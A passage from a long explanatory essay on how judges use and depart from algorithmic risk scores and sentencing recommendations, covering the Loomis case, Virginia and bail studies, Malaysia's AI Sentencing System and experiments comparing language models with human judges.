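The standards for proving guilt do not fully apply to prediction. A past crime can leave witnesses, fingerprints and stolen goods, but there is no such evidence of a future crime. A rule that accepted only such evidence would forbid every prediction, including those judges make without software when they grant bail or probation.

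The judge in the Loomis case had to decide what Loomis had done and assess what he might do later. On whether Loomis was driving when the shots were fired, the judge believed the prosecution because its version fitted the facts better. If he had reasoned that a man with a high violence score had probably taken part, he would have treated Loomis as Cohen's organiser treated the spectator. Using the same score to estimate what Loomis might do later is easier to defend, because nobody claims the estimate proves anything he has done.

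The defence weakens if the judge adds years in prison because of the estimate, since the defendant is punished more for belonging to a group. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit, calling risk scores a "poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be, because sentences also have purposes, such as retribution, that do not depend on future crime.

### One man in many groups

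A judge who uses group frequencies has to choose a group. Loomis belonged to the groups of 31-year-old men, men with 12 earlier arrests, fathers of infants and, according to Chesterman, trainee tattoo artists. Each group has its own re-arrest rate, and all of these rates can be correct. An expert witness for Loomis told the judge that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

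This is the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains why using every known fact cannot solve it. A group of people who match Loomis in every respect would contain only Loomis, whose future the judge is trying to predict. She therefore has to leave some facts out, and the answer she gets depends on which ones.

Suppose a court has two-year records for 1,000 released defendants. The table shows how many had a new arrest:

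| | Short record | Long record | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 of 400 (15%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Younger | 60 of 200 (30%) | 200 of 300 (67%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| All | 120 of 600 (20%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

One model uses only age and gives every older defendant 20% and every younger one 52%. Another uses only the criminal record and gives 20% for a short record and 60% for a long one. Both are perfectly calibrated on these data, as the totals in the table show. Yet an older man with a long record gets 20% from the first model and 60% from the second, and a judge who saw only one of the scores would have no sign of the disagreement.

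### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues prove that two people who accept the same data need not leave such a disagreement unresolved, because they can check what happened to the people on whom the models differ. In the example, the court would find that 40 of the 100 older defendants with long records had a new arrest, so both models were wrong about this group by 20 percentage points. Correcting both to 40% lowers each model's average squared error in the group from 0.28 to 0.24.

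The models also differ on the 200 younger defendants with short records. The age model gives them 52% and the record model 20%, but the actual rate was 30%. Correcting the age model to 30% reduces the gap to 10 points, and no gap in the table is now larger. If the court wants closer agreement, it can set a smaller limit on the gap and continue correcting the models.

In general, suppose two models differ by more than ε on a share α of all people. Divide those people according to which model gives the higher probability. One of the two groups must contain at least α/2 of all people. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, and the actual rate cannot be close to both, so at least one model is wrong on average by ε/2 or more. For that group and that model,

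share of people in the group × (average error)² ≥ αε² / 8

Shifting the model's predictions for the group by the average error reduces its squared error over the whole population by at least this amount. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. The number of past cases needed depends on how closely people want the models to agree, not on how many facts the models use.

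The models in the proof need not be computer programs. A judge who wrote down a probability for each of several hundred defendants could be tested against COMPAS in the same way, and the outcomes would show where one or both should change. "Extremely high risk", the phrase used at Loomis's sentencing, is too vague for such a test. Applying the correction to new defendants would also require a record of the judge's reasons. The test needs outcomes, which are missing for the defendants whom judges imprison.

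Roth and colleagues also stress that agreement does not establish truth. Each of the 100 older defendants with long records may have had a 40% chance of a new arrest, or 40 of them may have been bound to be arrested and the other 60 not. The records would look the same either way. In their example, if it rains on half of all days in no visible pattern, the data cannot show whether each day had an even chance of rain or whether every day's weather was fixed in advance.

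A new fact can therefore put the estimate in doubt again. Suppose 40 of the 100 men had steady jobs, and 10 of these were arrested again, compared with 30 of the 60 without jobs. A man with a job could now say that his risk is 25%, although both corrected models put it at 40%. Somebody could correct the models again, but the fact that matters most in a defendant's case may not have been recorded for enough other people.

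The models will also still disagree about some defendants after the corrections. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people in this position. The theorem guarantees that the group is small, but it doesn't establish Kasey's own probability. Roth and colleagues suggest that, because such cases are few, a court could give them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the defendant. Under the second option, an older man with a long record whom the models still placed at 20% and 60% would be treated as a 20% risk.

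## Judges who depart from risk scores

American courts usually leave judges free to disregard a risk score, as the judge in the Loomis case was. Virginia's judges have one of the longest records of doing so, having seen risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s. *Judging Risk* reports that Virginia was the first state to add the scores to its sentencing guidelines as a way to keep low-risk drug and property offenders out of prison.

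### Virginia's sentencing score

The main Virginia score covers people convicted of nonviolent felonies, mostly drug offences, theft and fraud. It estimates how likely they are to be convicted of another felony within three years of release. Anyone who scores below a cut-off gets a recommendation for a punishment other than jail or prison, but the judge decides.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) evaluated the score in two ways, one of which was to compare defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups are almost the same, but only those below the cut-off are recommended for an alternative punishment, so a jump in sentences at that point must come from the recommendation. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimated the jump at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months, so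 judges were clearly paying some attention to the recommendation. But in a 2019 draft of the study, they found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative punishment got one.

They also measured how outcomes changed when the score arrived, using 64,594 defendants convicted between 2001 and 2004. Some kinds of felony never received a score, so the change among those defendants shows what would probably have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the change among eligible defendants leaves the effect of the score:

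| | Eligible defendants before the score | Effect of the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79.1% | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19.2% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

(The intervals follow from the standard errors in the appendix.)

Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they did not jail fewer people overall, and reoffending did not fall. When Stevenson and Doleac extended the follow-up period to six or eight years, they found a barely statistically significant increase in reoffending of about one percentage point.

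The result was disappointing partly because the score predicts poorly. Its AUC, the measure of ranking used for the chest X-ray AI, is 0.58, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more facts about each defendant, but its AUC was only 0.59. They point out that everyone in the data had committed a similar, fairly minor crime, which removes the easy comparisons. In the 2019 draft, they also considered whether prison had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit of locking them up. They found the opposite for up to seven years after sentencing.

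Some judges who departed from the score may not have been disagreeing with it. If a judge never read the recommendation, a different sentence is not evidence that she knew better. In a survey of Virginia judges cited in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29% were "very familiar" with the tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. In Pennsylvania, which introduced a sentencing score in 2020, a researcher interviewed 23 judges and other court staff. Judges routinely ignored the tool, and some did not know that their courts were supposed to use it, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

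### Leniency towards young defendants

Virginia's judges departed from the risk score most systematically when the defendant was young. Among people with the same score and the same sentence recommended by the ordinary guidelines, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, according to figures in Stevenson and Doleac's appendix. In their 2019 draft, they estimated that the score raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

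Youth raises a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, since a 19-year-old seems less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern of departures suggests that judges had aims other than preventing crime.

Sentencing decisions alone cannot show whether a judge who departs from a risk score has made a mistake. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 40% chance of reoffending. One judge accepts the 40% but sends young people to prison only when the risk exceeds 50%, because she thinks they deserve less punishment. Another judge sends anyone to prison whose risk exceeds 30%, but wrongly puts this defendant's risk at 25%. Both keep him out of prison, but only the second judge has made a factual mistake. The first has made a judgement about blame, which arrest records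 cannot prove wrong.

Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter even after the appendix's adjustment for the more complex model's prediction, which uses exact age. This rules out the explanation that judges correctly saw that young defendants were less dangerous than the score suggested. Judges were either underestimating the risk or pursuing another aim, and the long tradition of leniency towards the young makes the second more likely. A possibility between the two is that judges were looking further ahead than the score, which covers only three years. A judge may expect a 19-year-old to grow out of crime over the next twenty years.

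A judge who doesn't know what goes into a risk score may punish a defendant for his youth without realising it, even if she thinks youth makes him less blameworthy. This can happen if she gives him a longer sentence because of a high score that is partly due to his age. To avoid this, she would need to know how many of his points came from his age.

### Judges' leniency as a source of missing outcomes

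When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, a judge mostly has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. He has not been convicted, so there is nothing to punish. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts this with sentencing, where judges also balance retribution and mercy. Findings about bail therefore can't simply be applied to sentencing, but they make it easier to tell whether a judge who departs from a risk score has predicted badly or has a different aim.

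Bail data lack outcomes for jailed defendants (the problem of selective labels). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this in New York City by using differences in judges' release rates. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants. The lenient judge's records then contain outcomes for many people like those the strict judge jailed.

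Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 800. An algorithm then goes through the lenient judge's 900 releases and picks the 100 with the highest predicted risk, as if it were jailing them too:

| | Released | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, minus the algorithm's 100 | 800 | 90 |

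The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge and prevented 23 missed court dates. Jailing the 100 people the algorithm chose would have prevented 45. Every figure in the table is observable, because the algorithm chooses only among people whom the lenient judge released.

The method can show what happens when an algorithm jails more people, but not what would happen if it released someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed. The last row also reflects decisions by both the judge and the algorithm, since the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps using information the algorithm lacked. If the court sends its more serious cases to particular judges, the groups are not comparable.

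A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The "crime" it predicted was missed court dates, the only risk that New York law allowed bail judges to consider. The simulation also assumed that the algorithm's decisions would take effect. In Virginia, judges were free to ignore the risk score and often did, and most of the hoped-for benefit did not occur.

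The estimates also depend on judges caring only about the outcome the algorithm predicts. Suppose a judge releases a mother of two small children who has a 35% risk of missing court and jails a man with no dependants whose risk is 30%. The comparison counts this as an error, although the judge may have known both risks and thought jailing the mother would do more harm. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed some other aims, though the data cannot cover every reason a judge might have. In their simulations, an algorithm could also reduce racial disparities in jailing, so a concern for racial equality would not explain the judges' worse results.

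In their 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults before trial as well as at sentencing, regardless of the law. If so, earlier bail studies have overestimated how often judges predict badly, and therefore the benefit of replacing their predictions.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail judges' decisions to override an algorithm's recommendations. The cases came from an American city, and the records begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

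"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to reject at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Random overrides make decisions worse. Suppose 40% of released defendants with high scores miss court or commit a new offence, compared with 10% of those with low scores. The algorithm recommends jailing everyone with a high score, but a judge releases ten of them and jails ten people with low scores. If she chose at random from each group, the ten she released would cause about four cases of misconduct, and jailing the other ten would prevent about one. To do as well as the algorithm, she would have to release ten people with high scores who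 were as safe as the ten people with low scores she jailed.

Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely than the others to use relevant information the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events. A judge overreacts, for example, by jailing everyone charged with a certain offence after one such defendant commits a notorious crime. Adding that one case to the thousands used to train an algorithm would hardly change its weights.

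How often a judge overrides the risk score doesn't show how good her decisions are. A judge who departs from the score in a tenth of her cases may be finding real exceptions or imagining them, and her confidence doesn't reliably indicate which, as with the loan officers who saw false exceptions. To find out, she would need to compare the outcomes of people she released against the algorithm's advice with the outcomes of people other judges released. A court could calculate this, but most judges never receive the results.

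### One score in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) makes a judge's bail decisions more accurate. Each arrested person's case was randomly assigned to a judge's decision with or without the PSA score and the county's recommendation. The judge could release the person on a promise to return or require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

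*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) later reported a trial of the same score covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table shows the share of all cases in which the judge's decision conflicted with the recommendation. The Dane County figures come from a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
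|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stricter than the score | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the score | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All conflicts | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both places, judges agreed with the recommendation more often when they could see it. In Dane County, their decisions were wrong about as often with the score as without it. A decision counted as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without it, or released someone who went on to commit a new offence.

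Researchers can measure whether the score changes the number of people who receive cash bail unnecessarily, even though they can't observe the number itself. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 people arrested would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows this figure, but random assignment makes it about the same for cases with and without the score. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the score and 620 with it, the number who receive unnecessary cash bail falls from 150 to 130. The difference would still be 20 if the unknown figure were 800. Unlike the New York method, this one doesn't require some judges to be more lenient than others.

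Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had replaced the judge's decision. Following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, while the data showed no clear difference in the number of releases followed by a new offence. The judge's decisions were better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release. Below that ratio the result was unclear, and the data didn't favour the recommendation at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

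The Dane County and New York results may be compatible, because they come from different comparisons. The New York method compares a judge and an algorithm that release the same number of people. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the score, the recommendation was cash bail in 36% and the judge required it in 25%. A stricter rule imposes more unnecessary bail even if it distinguishes risky people from safe ones equally well. The Dane County result may therefore show only that the county set its thresholds too low, which it could correct without changing the score. The result also comes from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

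Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the score helped the judge decide which recommendations to reject. They found that following the recommendation would be worthwhile only for people with high scores on nearly every measure. Following it only for those people would have reduced errors by at most one percentage point.

The Utah judges decided from the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal record they chose to look up. There was no hearing, there were no lawyers, and the judges never met the defendants. They had little of the contextual information that is supposed to justify overrides, yet they departed from the recommendation in more than half of all cases, mostly to be stricter.

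Judges may still have learned something from the officer's account. When the score favoured release but the judge did not see it, 14.0% of the people given cash bail had a new offence on record within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. This suggests that judges picked out somewhat riskier people. The gap may understate the difference in risk, since people can't offend outside while they are in jail. But cash bail can also cause crime, for example if someone loses his job because of a week in jail. Imai and colleagues warn that raw figures like these cannot show which decisions were right.

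### Overrides that use contextual information

Judges may override a risk score because of contextual information, such as an officer's note that the defendant had threatened a witness. If so, the defendants they release should get into less trouble than those they detain with the same score would have if released. Doctors passed a similar test when they told apart emergency patients whom the formula scored identically.

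Evidence from Angelova and colleagues suggests that only about one judge in ten makes better bail decisions by departing from risk scores. The others may still have useful information but, like the loan officer in the earlier example, cancel out its benefit by also departing from the score in cases they wrongly see as exceptions.

### Overrides that express other aims

In other overrides, the judge accepts the prediction but rejects the recommendation. Leniency towards young defendants is probably an example, as is releasing a high-risk defendant because jail would not help. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen without intervention. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of arrest if released without cash bail. Requiring bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 30%, perhaps because the second has an addiction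 that bail does not address. Both have the same score, but the judge has a reason to require bail only for the first. To choose well, she needs to know the risk under each option and how bad each outcome would be.

Judges sometimes override risk scores for reasons that have more to do with themselves than the defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election followed recommendations to detain high-risk people much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Misconduct before trial changed little. The judges had the same kind of contextual information throughout, so at least some of their usual overrides must have depended on how much public attention they expected.

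A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the algorithm's prediction stayed the same. A judge who releases someone on official advice has less to fear if that person reoffends, so she may follow the advice without thinking it more accurate than her own view. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft suggests the same explanation for the sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia. The guidelines used the offenders' risk scores only to allow longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average, perhaps because a low score protected judges from blame for being lenient.

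Consistent departures from risk scores can reflect bias rather than a legitimate aim, and the two can look much alike in the data. In Virginia, black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than others with the same score, the same guideline sentence and the same predicted risk from the more complex model. Judges may not have intended this disparity or known about it.

### Overrides that are noise

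Noise is variation in judges' decisions that can't be explained by the facts of the case or by any aim the judge would defend. It is hard to measure directly, because a departure from a risk score that looks random may depend on a fact nobody recorded. In a 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that bail judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

Virginia's data give a rough idea of how much variation in sentencing remains unexplained. The risk score and five personal facts, including youth and sex, account for 7% of the variation in sentence length (measured in logarithms). Adding the sentence recommended by the ordinary guidelines, which reflects the crime and the defendant's record, raises this to 35%, and adding the judge's identity raises it to 39%. Two judges who would give the same defendant different sentences must have different aims, or at least one of them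 must be influenced by something irrelevant. The remaining 61% could be due to contextual information, aims that vary from case to case, or noise, and the records are not enough to tell which.

A court could learn more about why a judge departs from a risk score by asking her to write down her own estimate of the risk each time. If she keeps a young defendant out of prison and writes 20% where the score implies 40%, she is disputing the prediction, and the outcomes of enough such cases will show whether she is right. If she writes 40%, she accepts the prediction and has decided on other grounds, so a new conviction would not prove her wrong. A judge who couldn't give an estimate, or whose estimates for similar defendants varied widely without a reason, would learn that her overrides may not rest on a reliable assessment of risk.

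## Systems that recommend the sentence itself

A risk score predicts an event, such as a new arrest, so courts can check it against what happens to the people they release. They cannot check a recommended sentence this way, because no later event shows that ten months in prison was the right punishment. Malaysian courts have used software that recommends sentences since 2020, and judges often depart from its suggestions.

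### The Malaysian system

In February 2020, a magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, in the state of Sabah, used the AI Sentencing System for the first time. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems for the courts of Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak. At first it covered only rape and drug possession, and its recommendations drew on cases from 2014 to 2019, according to the technology site SoyaCincau (2020). David Wong, then chief judge of the two states, said courts everywhere face complaints about inconsistent sentences, and that the system would cure the inconsistency and save magistrates from looking up old cases during hearings.

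The magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the amount of the drug. An algorithm then recommends a sentence based on patterns in comparable past cases, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) explains. The recommendation therefore reflects the sentences courts usually gave similar offenders. The magistrate has to decide what sentence this offender ought to get, and the recommendation helps only if those past sentences were mostly right.

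The court heard two drug cases on the first day. An unemployed man of 26 received nine months, as the system recommended, according to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*. In the other case, the system recommended ten months for Denis Modili, who had possessed 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, but the magistrate imposed twelve to send "a clear message" to offenders and would-be offenders. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why, so the reduction is poor evidence that the system was right. The High Court may have given deterrence less weight than the magistrate did, or thought that even ten months was harsh for such a small amount.

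The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, analysed cases from the two states and found that judges followed the recommendation in only a third of them. Judges reduced some suggested sentences because of mitigating factors and increased others, MalaysiaNow (2022) reported. The recommendation summarises past practice, so such frequent departures suggest that the summary is poor or that past sentences varied too much for any single figure to match them.

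### What the defence lawyers objected to

At the first hearing, the defence argued that the system violated Article 5 of the constitution, under which nobody may lose their liberty except in accordance with law, and Article 8, which guarantees equality before the law. Malaysia answered in a submission to the UN that the system is only a "non-binding guideline for judges".

Equality is a reason both for and against using these systems. Two people who committed the same offence should not get different sentences because they came before different magistrates, and giving the magistrates the same recommendation makes this less likely. But the system also uses occupation and marital status. If unemployed offenders received longer sentences in the past, it may recommend longer sentences for them now, whether or not the earlier courts had a good reason. The company removed race from the data, but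 an algorithm can partly infer race from facts correlated with it.

Hamid Ismail, a lawyer quoted in SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022), objected that AI, unlike judges, cannot consider mitigating factors or use discretion. A magistrate can partly make up for this by adjusting the recommendation, as many did. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2022) reported another objection, that sentences change with the times and with public opinion. Adjusting for one offender's circumstances does not solve this, because a system trained on cases from 2014 to 2019 recommends what judges thought right in those years.

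### The system's spread and present status

In July 2021, the Malaysian judiciary announced that it would gradually introduce AI sentencing guidelines in the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia. The recommendations were still based on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak. This raises the reference class problem again, because courts in Kuala Lumpur may have sentenced differently. In a Kuala Lumpur assault case that year, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800. The higher fine may reflect a different view of the offence or simply a different local norm.

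In 2025, a man sentenced to ten months for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine appealed, arguing in part that the sentence the AI recommended was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant, not because it matched the recommendation. The system had also suggested ten months for Modili, who had one-seventh of the amount. The two men's criminal records or other circumstances may explain why the recommendations were the same despite the difference in amount.

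As of July 2026, the Oxford Institute describes AI sentencing tools as being in use nationwide. Judges receive no mandatory training in AI, and no AI-specific rules govern criminal proceedings. The government plans to introduce a general AI bill in the second half of 2026, but its published proposals do not cover criminal procedure.

### Recommendations before a decision and warnings after it

Some Chinese courts have tried software that compares a judge's proposed sentence with past ones and warns her if hers deviates too far. In principle, this lets her form her own view before she learns what other courts did. The order matters because seeing a suggested sentence first can influence a judge even if she knows that it should not.

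Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, asked 299 judges from seven countries, including China, to decide an appeal and set a prison sentence. Each judge also saw a short, medium or long "anchor", a figure that had no legal bearing on the sentence. The researchers estimated that these anchors had more influence than precedent, although the effect of precedent was barely detectable. A magistrate who sees a recommendation of ten months and imposes twelve might therefore have chosen eighteen without it. The recorded difference of two months would then understate the disagreement.

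A warning avoids this problem but still pressures the judge to conform. It also appears only when she departs from past practice. If most courts have been punishing an offence too harshly, the system will warn judges who correct the mistake but not those who repeat it.

### A war crimes appeal for judges and GPT-4o

The Malaysian system learned from the sentences judges imposed. Language models learn largely from text, including the reasons judges write for their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn showed in an experiment with US federal judges that those reasons can differ from what influenced the judges (*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, 2016).

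Researchers gave 31 judges up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Different judges saw different versions of the case, which varied in whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. None of the judges' written reasons mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

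Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. It resembled the 91 American law students whose results appear in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024). The table adds two later experiments with judges:

| | Effect of law or precedent | Effect of sympathy |
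|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges, war crimes appeal | None detectable | Strong |
| 91 US law students, same appeal | Strong | None comparable |
| GPT-4o, same appeal | Strong | None comparable |
| 299 judges in seven countries, similar appeal | Barely detectable | Estimated to be larger than that of precedent |
| 61 US federal judges, car accident case | Weak at best | None found |

The last row comes from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). Its finding is a reason for caution about the original result, which was based on about 15 judges for each defendant. Judges may respond to sympathy in some kinds of case and not in others.

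In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran describe trying to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but labelled them legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges' departures from strict law may be a virtue, since most people would rather have judges than students decide cases.

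But judges could be better than students for other reasons and still be wrong to favour a sympathetic defendant. If they thought sympathy was a good reason to decide an appeal, at least some of them would probably have mentioned it. None did, which suggests that they didn't notice its influence or didn't think they could defend it.

The experiment also involved an appeal, not a sentencing. The judges had to decide whether the lower court had applied the law correctly, and the defendant's character had no bearing on that. At sentencing, the law often requires the judge to consider character, remorse and family circumstances. A system that ignored these factors would make a legal mistake, and the experiment does not show whether GPT-4o would ignore them.

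### Newer models and actual sentences

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments using short written cases. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. Unlike in Posner and Saran's experiment, prompts about sympathy made the models somewhat less rigid. They were still far more rigid than people.

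In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another experiment, in which judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges gave inconsistent answers and made some errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. This is strong evidence that the models are skilled at applying rules that determine an answer, but sentencing rules usually leave a judge a wide choice.

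Other studies cast doubt on whether language models judge consistently and impartially. *Judge Dread* (Suttle, 2026) reports tests of 20 language models or set-ups on real appeals that had divided the judges. Other models wrote the arguments, and the researchers randomly assigned them to sides. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on which model judged the case. Nobody has run the same test on human judges, so they may be just as easy to persuade. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All*, six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. So the finding that sympathy did not sway GPT-4o in one appeal does not show that language models ignore irrelevant facts at sentencing.

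*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark, and all the models came closer to it than the judges themselves did. The researchers argue that this puts the models closer to any plausible correct sentence.

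A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically are, yet further from the correct sentence. Suppose three judges give five, seven and nine years, and a model gives eight. The average is seven, so the model is off by one year and the judges by 1.33 years on average. But if the correct sentence is five years, the model is off by three years and the judges by only two on average. The model did better against the judges' average because its sentence was near the middle, which is a weakness if the middle is wrong.

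### Three meanings of a conflict

The Malaysian system bases its recommendations on past sentences, so a magistrate who rejects a recommendation may only be departing from what earlier courts did. Whether that departure is a mistake depends on her reasons.

The judge may also have made an error of law or fact, for example by exceeding the legal maximum or counting a conviction that belongs to someone else. Another lawyer can check for such errors in the statute or the case file, so in these cases a sentence can clearly be wrong. The system can be wrong in the same way if someone enters the wrong drug weight.

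Or the judge may have a different view of what the offender deserves, how far the sentence should deter others, or when to show mercy. The magistrate who gave Modili twelve months cited deterrence. Her reasoning rests partly on a prediction that longer sentences reduce offending, which researchers could test by comparing places where courts give longer and shorter sentences. Even if the extra two months did deter a few people, that would not show it was fair to impose them on Modili. Judgements about what an offender deserves or when to show mercy are even harder to test, because they do not depend on what happens after sentencing.

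### Whether consistency shows that a sentence is right

Wong's case for the system does not require anyone to know the correct sentence. Suppose two judges see the same facts, and one gives 6 months and the other 14. If a single standard determines one correct sentence, they cannot both have applied it correctly. Call the two sentences x and y, and the correct one s. Then

|x − s| + |y − s| ≥ |x − y|

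The two errors add up to at least eight months, so at least one judge is wrong by four months or more, but the disagreement alone does not show which one.

The argument fails if the standard allows a range. If a law permits anything from 6 to 14 months, both judges may be acting lawfully, even if one gives more weight to deterrence and the other to mercy. A defender of consistency can reply that the offender's punishment should still not depend on which judge hears the case. On this view, equal treatment is part of what makes a sentence right, so a sentence can be wrong because of how it compares with others.

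Even if past sentences were wrong on average, following the average has an advantage. For judges who sentence people on identical facts,

average squared error = variance of their sentences + (average sentence − s)²

Suppose half the judges give 6 months and half give 14. The average is 10 and the variance is 16. If the correct sentence is 8 months, the judges' average squared error is 20, compared with 4 for a system that always recommends 10. If the correct sentence is 2 months, the figures are 80 and 64. The system's error is lower by 16, the variance, whatever the correct sentence is.

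The error that the judges share remains. Court records can be used to measure how much sentences vary, but not how far the average is from the correct sentence. If a court gave everyone 10 months when they deserved 2, it would look perfectly consistent, and a judge who gave 2 months would seem to be the one making a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the cases really are identical. If the people who got 6 months had entered treatment for addiction and those who got 14 had not, the difference might be justified. A system that did not record treatment would recommend 10 months for everyone, which would be too long for those who had entered treatment and too short for the rest.

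Using the system can also make past practice look better supported than it is. Suppose a hundred old sentences average 10 months but vary widely. Judges then follow the system's recommendation of 10 months in the next hundred cases, and the developers add those cases to the data. The system now has twice as many cases, with the same average and much less variation. A judge who thinks 10 months is too long seems to face a stronger consensus, although the judges in the hundred new cases may not have decided independently what the offenders deserved.

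## Whose judgement to follow: the philosophical positions

A judge who learns that a hundred colleagues gave ten months has to decide how much their disagreement with her should change her mind. Philosophers have mostly studied such questions through disagreements between two people who are equally well placed to answer. They have separately discussed how to treat the judgement of someone who is better placed. Philosophers now apply both discussions to AI, though neither began with it.

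### Disagreement between equals

An epistemic peer is someone who has equally good evidence on a question and is equally reliable at answering it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, working out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

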